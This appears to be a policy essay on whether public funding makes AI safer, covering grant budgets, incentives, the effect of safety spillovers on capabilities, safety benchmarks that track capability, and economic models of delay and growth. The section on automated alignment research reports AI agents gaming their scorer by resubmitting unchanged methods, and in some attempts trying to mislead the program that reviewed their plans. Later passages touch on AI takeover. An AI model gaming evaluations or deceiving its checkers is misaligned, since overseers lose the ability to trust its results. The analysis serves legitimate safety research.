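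In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that even without a treaty, rival states will probably sabotage any project that threatens to give one country control of superintelligence. They expect states to begin with spying and cyberattacks and to bomb data centres only if milder methods fail. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The analogy is imperfect because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a foreign data centre was close to superintelligence. It might start a war over an ordinary project by attacking too early, or wait until an attack would achieve nothing.

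Sharing the benefits works in the opposite way, by making it less painful to lose. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to give away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits. In the race model, a similar promise between countries would lower *e*, because each could expect to do reasonably well if the other won. But nobody could force a country with an obedient superintelligence to pay. The promise would be more credible if governments shared some benefits from the start, such as medicines and access to existing models.

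All these penalties are easier to use against large training runs than against research, because a data centre with thousands of chips is easier to find than five people with a new algorithm. If those five people have a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalties deter the state only if it would lose more than nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from escaping detection. A ban on research alone would therefore need much harsher penalties than a limit on training, even though its inspectors would be more likely to accuse someone wrongly.

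## Does public funding make AI safer?

A government can pay for safety research without inspecting a foreign laboratory or threatening anyone with sanctions. This funding makes AI safer only if it pays for work that companies would not have done anyway and that advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities.

### The amounts involved

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project. It offered up to £1 million per project and £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). The fund later passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Only part of the money is public, since Anthropic and several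 philanthropic funders also support the programme (UK government, *The Alignment Project*).

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, which averaged £450,000. Griffin expected a second round in the summer. But UK AISI later wrote on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it planned other academic grants.

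The institute has advertised an annual budget of £66 million for all its work. In early 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. By comparison, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Spending | Amount | What the figure counts |
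|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | Money from governments, companies and philanthropists together |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (about $90 million) | The whole institute, including its tests of models |
| CAISI, its American counterpart | At least $84 million a year | What the Institute for Progress wants Congress to provide |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | Planned technical safety grants from one foundation |
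| Four technology companies | About $725 billion in 2026 | Planned spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets |

The four companies would spend the yearly budget proposed for CAISI in about an hour. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because many of the new data centres will serve ordinary customers and AI companies also pay for safety research that isn't in the table. A good safety method can also cost little to invent and then work on millions of chips.

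Companies' own promises have been an uncertain substitute for public funding. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Yoshua Bengio and others have asked for much more, with at least a third of AI research budgets going to safety and ethical use.

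### Why companies may spend too little

A company that causes a catastrophe bears only part of the harm. Suppose a $2 billion safety project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so the project would save it only $1 billion on average, and it has no financial reason to go ahead. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, the same project is worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States alone. The lives of the company's owners are a tiny part of that total.

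A company that publishes a safety method also helps rivals that did not pay to develop it, but if it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models remain dangerous. Competition further discourages safety work if that work takes chips and staff from the next model.

Companies already have a commercial reason to fund safety work that makes their products more useful. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and alignment as a way to remove it. Companies probably underfund protection against rare disasters much more than they underfund reliability.

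A subsidy for research that companies already want may replace money they would have spent on it themselves. If a company receives $10 million for safety research and moves $7 million of its own to capabilities research, safety research gains only $3 million, and most of the subsidy has in effect funded faster AI development. It is unclear how often AI companies would do this. The risk is lower when grants go to university mathematicians or cognitive scientists, as many of the Alignment Project's do, because these researchers have no capabilities budget to expand. The programme had about 740 unsuccessful applications, so more money could probably fund additional research, but it is unclear how much of that research would have been good.

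### When safety research speeds up the danger

Additional research can still fail if it spills over into capabilities. Suppose that safety needs ten years at the present level of effort, and that dangerous capability arrives in six. A government triples the effort. Progress rises only as the square root of effort, because the best projects already have money and new researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Safety then takes

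10 ÷ √3 ≈ 5.8 years,

which is just in time. But if the same research brings dangerous capability forward to 5.5 years, the subsidy fails. The government has saved more than four years on safety and lost only six months on capability, yet people still face the danger before they have the protection.

The margin in this example is less than three months. A bigger programme might do better, depending on how quickly the spillovers grow. In the table, each extra unit of effort (equal to the present level) brings the danger forward by either three or six months.

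| Total effort, as a multiple of today's | Safety ready after | Danger arrives: no spillover | Three months earlier per extra unit | Six months earlier per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 7.1 years | 6 years | 5.75 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 | 5.8 years | 6 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 6 years | 5.25 years | 4.5 years |
| 6 | 4.1 years | 6 years | 4.75 years | 3.5 years |

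With the smaller spillover, tripling the effort is not enough, but quadrupling it is. With the larger one, no amount of effort is enough. The programme comes closest at four to five times today's level, but safety still arrives more than five months late. These results also depend on the assumption that progress rises as the square root of effort. If it rose only as the cube root, tripling the effort would cut the ten years to 6.9, which is too late even with no spillover.

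A funder has to know how much safety an extra pound buys and how much capability comes with it. Both are hard to measure, but the history of learning from human feedback shows that the gain in capability can be large.

### Safety scores that measure capability

A funder might judge research by whether it improves scores on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such scores measure something other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the tests so that this single score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 per cent. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test.

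A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and minus 100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues regard anything below 40 per cent as low. In every row of the table, a higher score on the test means a safer model.

| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; researchers use it to study how to supervise AI | 89% |
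| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

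About half of the safety tests examined in "Safetywashing", a paper by Ren and colleagues, closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety, which is what the title means. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have the same incentive when they apply for grants. More capable models did worse on some other tests, so nobody can expect those problems to disappear as models grow.

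The study is better evidence about mislabelled research than about spillovers. It shows that more capable models score higher on many safety tests, but not that work on those tests makes models more capable, which would ruin the subsidy in the example. It used models from early 2024, such as Llama 3, and the correlations may be different now. It also omits some areas, including research on what happens inside models, because they had no established tests.

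Later work gives more reasons for caution but doesn't measure the spillovers directly. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a safety fund whose money partly leaks into capabilities. In the model, the fund stops helping once leakage passes a limit, which is lower when safety has further to catch up. The paper proposes funding only projects whose correlation with capability, measured as Ren and colleagues do, is well below that limit. But a correlation between the scores of finished models is a poor estimate of how much a new project will leak. The rule might reject a harmless project because capable models happen to do well on its test.

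Even a test unrelated to capability cannot prove that a model is safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas ordinary AI research shows what it can do. If a model behaves well in 99.9 per cent of cases, a regulator learns more from the remaining 0.1 per cent. A funder who pays for higher average scores may get them without any improvement in the worst cases.

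### Automated alignment research

AI systems can now do some safety research, which could let each grant fund more of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce them. Two of the three did this work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

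For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. It gave a method zero overall unless it improved every score, and it disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

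The best methods reduced all ten faults. The gains also appeared on a test the agents had not known about, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

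The contest was unequal because the humans submitted an idea once and could not improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat it as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human judgement, the agents started from a human idea in 30 further runs, which did about as well as 30 runs without one.

Even so, the agents' model fees are low compared with a researcher's pay. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, plus the price of the chips. One human researcher, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

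Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on the simulated conversations to 65 per cent. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is some evidence that today's AI can help align its successors, but the experiment covered only one pair of models, with similar abilities, and only the ten faults.

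The study's main limitation is that all ten faults it examined already have tests. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence would keep its goals, or for a fault that appears only after a model has worked alone for days. Such tests would also be slow, so alignment might improve less quickly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. The study also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

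Chen and colleagues also found and excluded cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 did the final checking, so the count omits any cheating that this model could not recognise. If a problem has no reliable test, a deceptive result could be mistaken for a discovery.

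The same kind of system could improve any score, including a capability score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. If automation doubled the speed of both safety and capability research in the example above, safety would take five years and dangerous capability three. Safety comes first only if automation speeds it up at least 1.67 times as much as it speeds up capabilities. Public money could raise that ratio by paying for tests of faults that nobody can yet measure, because automated researchers can work on a fault once there is a good test for it.

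### Taxing, delaying and subsidising

Economists have compared these policies in models of the whole economy. Their recommendations differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what time and money can achieve.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that when society does not yet understand the dangers of a powerful technology, it should adopt it slowly at first and speed up as people learn about the risks. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of $100 billion a year for five years, but has a one-in-ten chance of causing $2 trillion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now is worth 500 − 200 = $300 billion on average. If people will know after one year whether it is dangerous, they can wait and adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 400 = $360 billion on average. If they learn nothing in that year, waiting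 just costs them $100 billion in benefits.

The result depends on people learning about the danger while they wait. If they learn mainly by using the technology, faster adoption may be better. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that grows faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly, if the damage it could do is large and grows with its productivity. In their model, companies adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. A uniform rule helps but is usually not enough, and Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. The model concerns the use of AI, so it does not directly support a ban on research. Slower adoption by hospitals and banks would not reduce the danger from an unreleased AI system.

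Charles Jones of Stanford finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion, more than 3,500 times the budget proposed for CAISI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the country in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its national income to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

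Jones's calculation depends on the assumption that spending reduces the risk. One per cent of American national income is about $900 per person a year, or $9,000 over ten years. At $10 million per life, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.09 percentage points, which is about a tenth of a 1 per cent risk. That may be a modest requirement, but the present field could hardly absorb so much money, and a fund with large spillovers might raise the risk. The calculation shows that success would be extremely valuable, which is a good reason to find out what works, but it does not identify a programme that would succeed.

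Governments can accept this kind of argument without holding unusual moral views. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of living citizens, already implies that governments should spend much more to guard against catastrophes.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually makes survival more likely. They start from the idea that each stage of technology carries a certain risk per year. If humanity must pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one, getting through it faster lowers the total risk. At 0.2 per cent a year, a stage that lasts 50 years carries a total risk of about 9.5 per cent. If progress doubles in speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk is about 4.9 per cent. Richer societies are also willing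 to give up more consumption for safety, so growth may bring stricter policies.

This argument assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology grows as (1 + *t*)ᵏ, while safety measures reduce its danger in proportion to (1 + *t*)⁻², however fast technology grows. The yearly risk is then (1 + *t*)ᵏ⁻². If *k* is 0.5, the risks add up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of survival is *e*⁻², or about 14 per cent. If faster progress raises *k* to 1.5, the total becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

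AI resembles the counterexample if capabilities can be sped up but alignment cannot, as supporters of a ban believe. The result also changes if each new experiment carries a fixed risk, rather than the risk depending on how long we remain at a given stage of technology. Running an experiment sooner then leaves the total risk the same, and only never running it helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that differential development, as Bostrom proposed, may reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their theory is thus compatible with subsidising safety research in particular. The later version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high, though growth can still be too fast.

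Another objection to the idea that wealth makes societies careful is that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. A commenter made this objection to a 2019 draft in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. AI development already shows some of this, since the world's richest companies and countries are the ones racing.

Gan's model is the closest to current policy because it addresses where extra safety research should get its chips. It starts with a company that gives 50 per cent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. It assumes that AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company moves compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, the chance falls to 51 per cent. If the chance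 starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. These results depend on the assumed risks, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts.

Taking the chips from capabilities research instead would slow the frontier and give safety research more time. Halving capabilities research's share of compute reduces its speed by only about 30 per cent. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when capabilities research is finished. Which source harms customers less therefore depends on how many of those chips could later serve them. Gan finds that taking some compute from capabilities research harms customers less if they would end up with less than 63.5 per cent of all compute. According to one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a share that large, taking chips from capabilities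 research harms customers less however many chips they could later receive. A government that only adds grants does not give safety research this extra time, because capabilities research continues at full speed.

### Would safe AI stop others from building unsafe AI?

Even a successful programme might protect people only from the AI systems that use its methods. McGinnis hoped that friendly AI would arrive first and then help defend against the rest. The best argument for this view is that a capable, trustworthy system could do in months what would take human defenders years. It could repair software before criminals attacked it, design medicines and help inspectors look for covert projects. Its developers could also share the safety method. Most rivals would have good reason to adopt it if it were cheap and did not slow their models down, because nobody wants to lose control of their own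 AI.

Timing weakens this case. If safe AI arrives eight months before a careless rival catches up, but defences take 18 months to design, manufacture and install, people are exposed for ten months. The Institute for Progress warns that in some fields defences might not be ready in time. A rival could also steal the safe model and remove its safeguards, or reject the safety method because it costs too much. The method protects people only if every careless developer adopts it, and the last to adopt it will have the least interest in doing so.

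Trying to be first can also make the first system less safe. *Against racing to AGI* observes that much safety research consists of testing and using the latest models. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a stronger one replaces it. A subsidy for safe AI could therefore lose some of its value if the government presents it as a way to beat a rival.

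A superintelligence that obeyed its makers might stop other AI projects by force, with or without other governments' consent. This is the strongest sense in which safe AI could prevent unsafe AI, and it would give whoever controlled the system enormous power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques increase the danger of catastrophic misuse, because a system that follows instructions precisely will also follow a malicious person's. The paper suggests looking for methods that reduce the risk of an AI takeover without giving anyone such precise control, and asking alignment researchers to assess how others might misuse their work. A public funder could make that assessment a condition of its grants.
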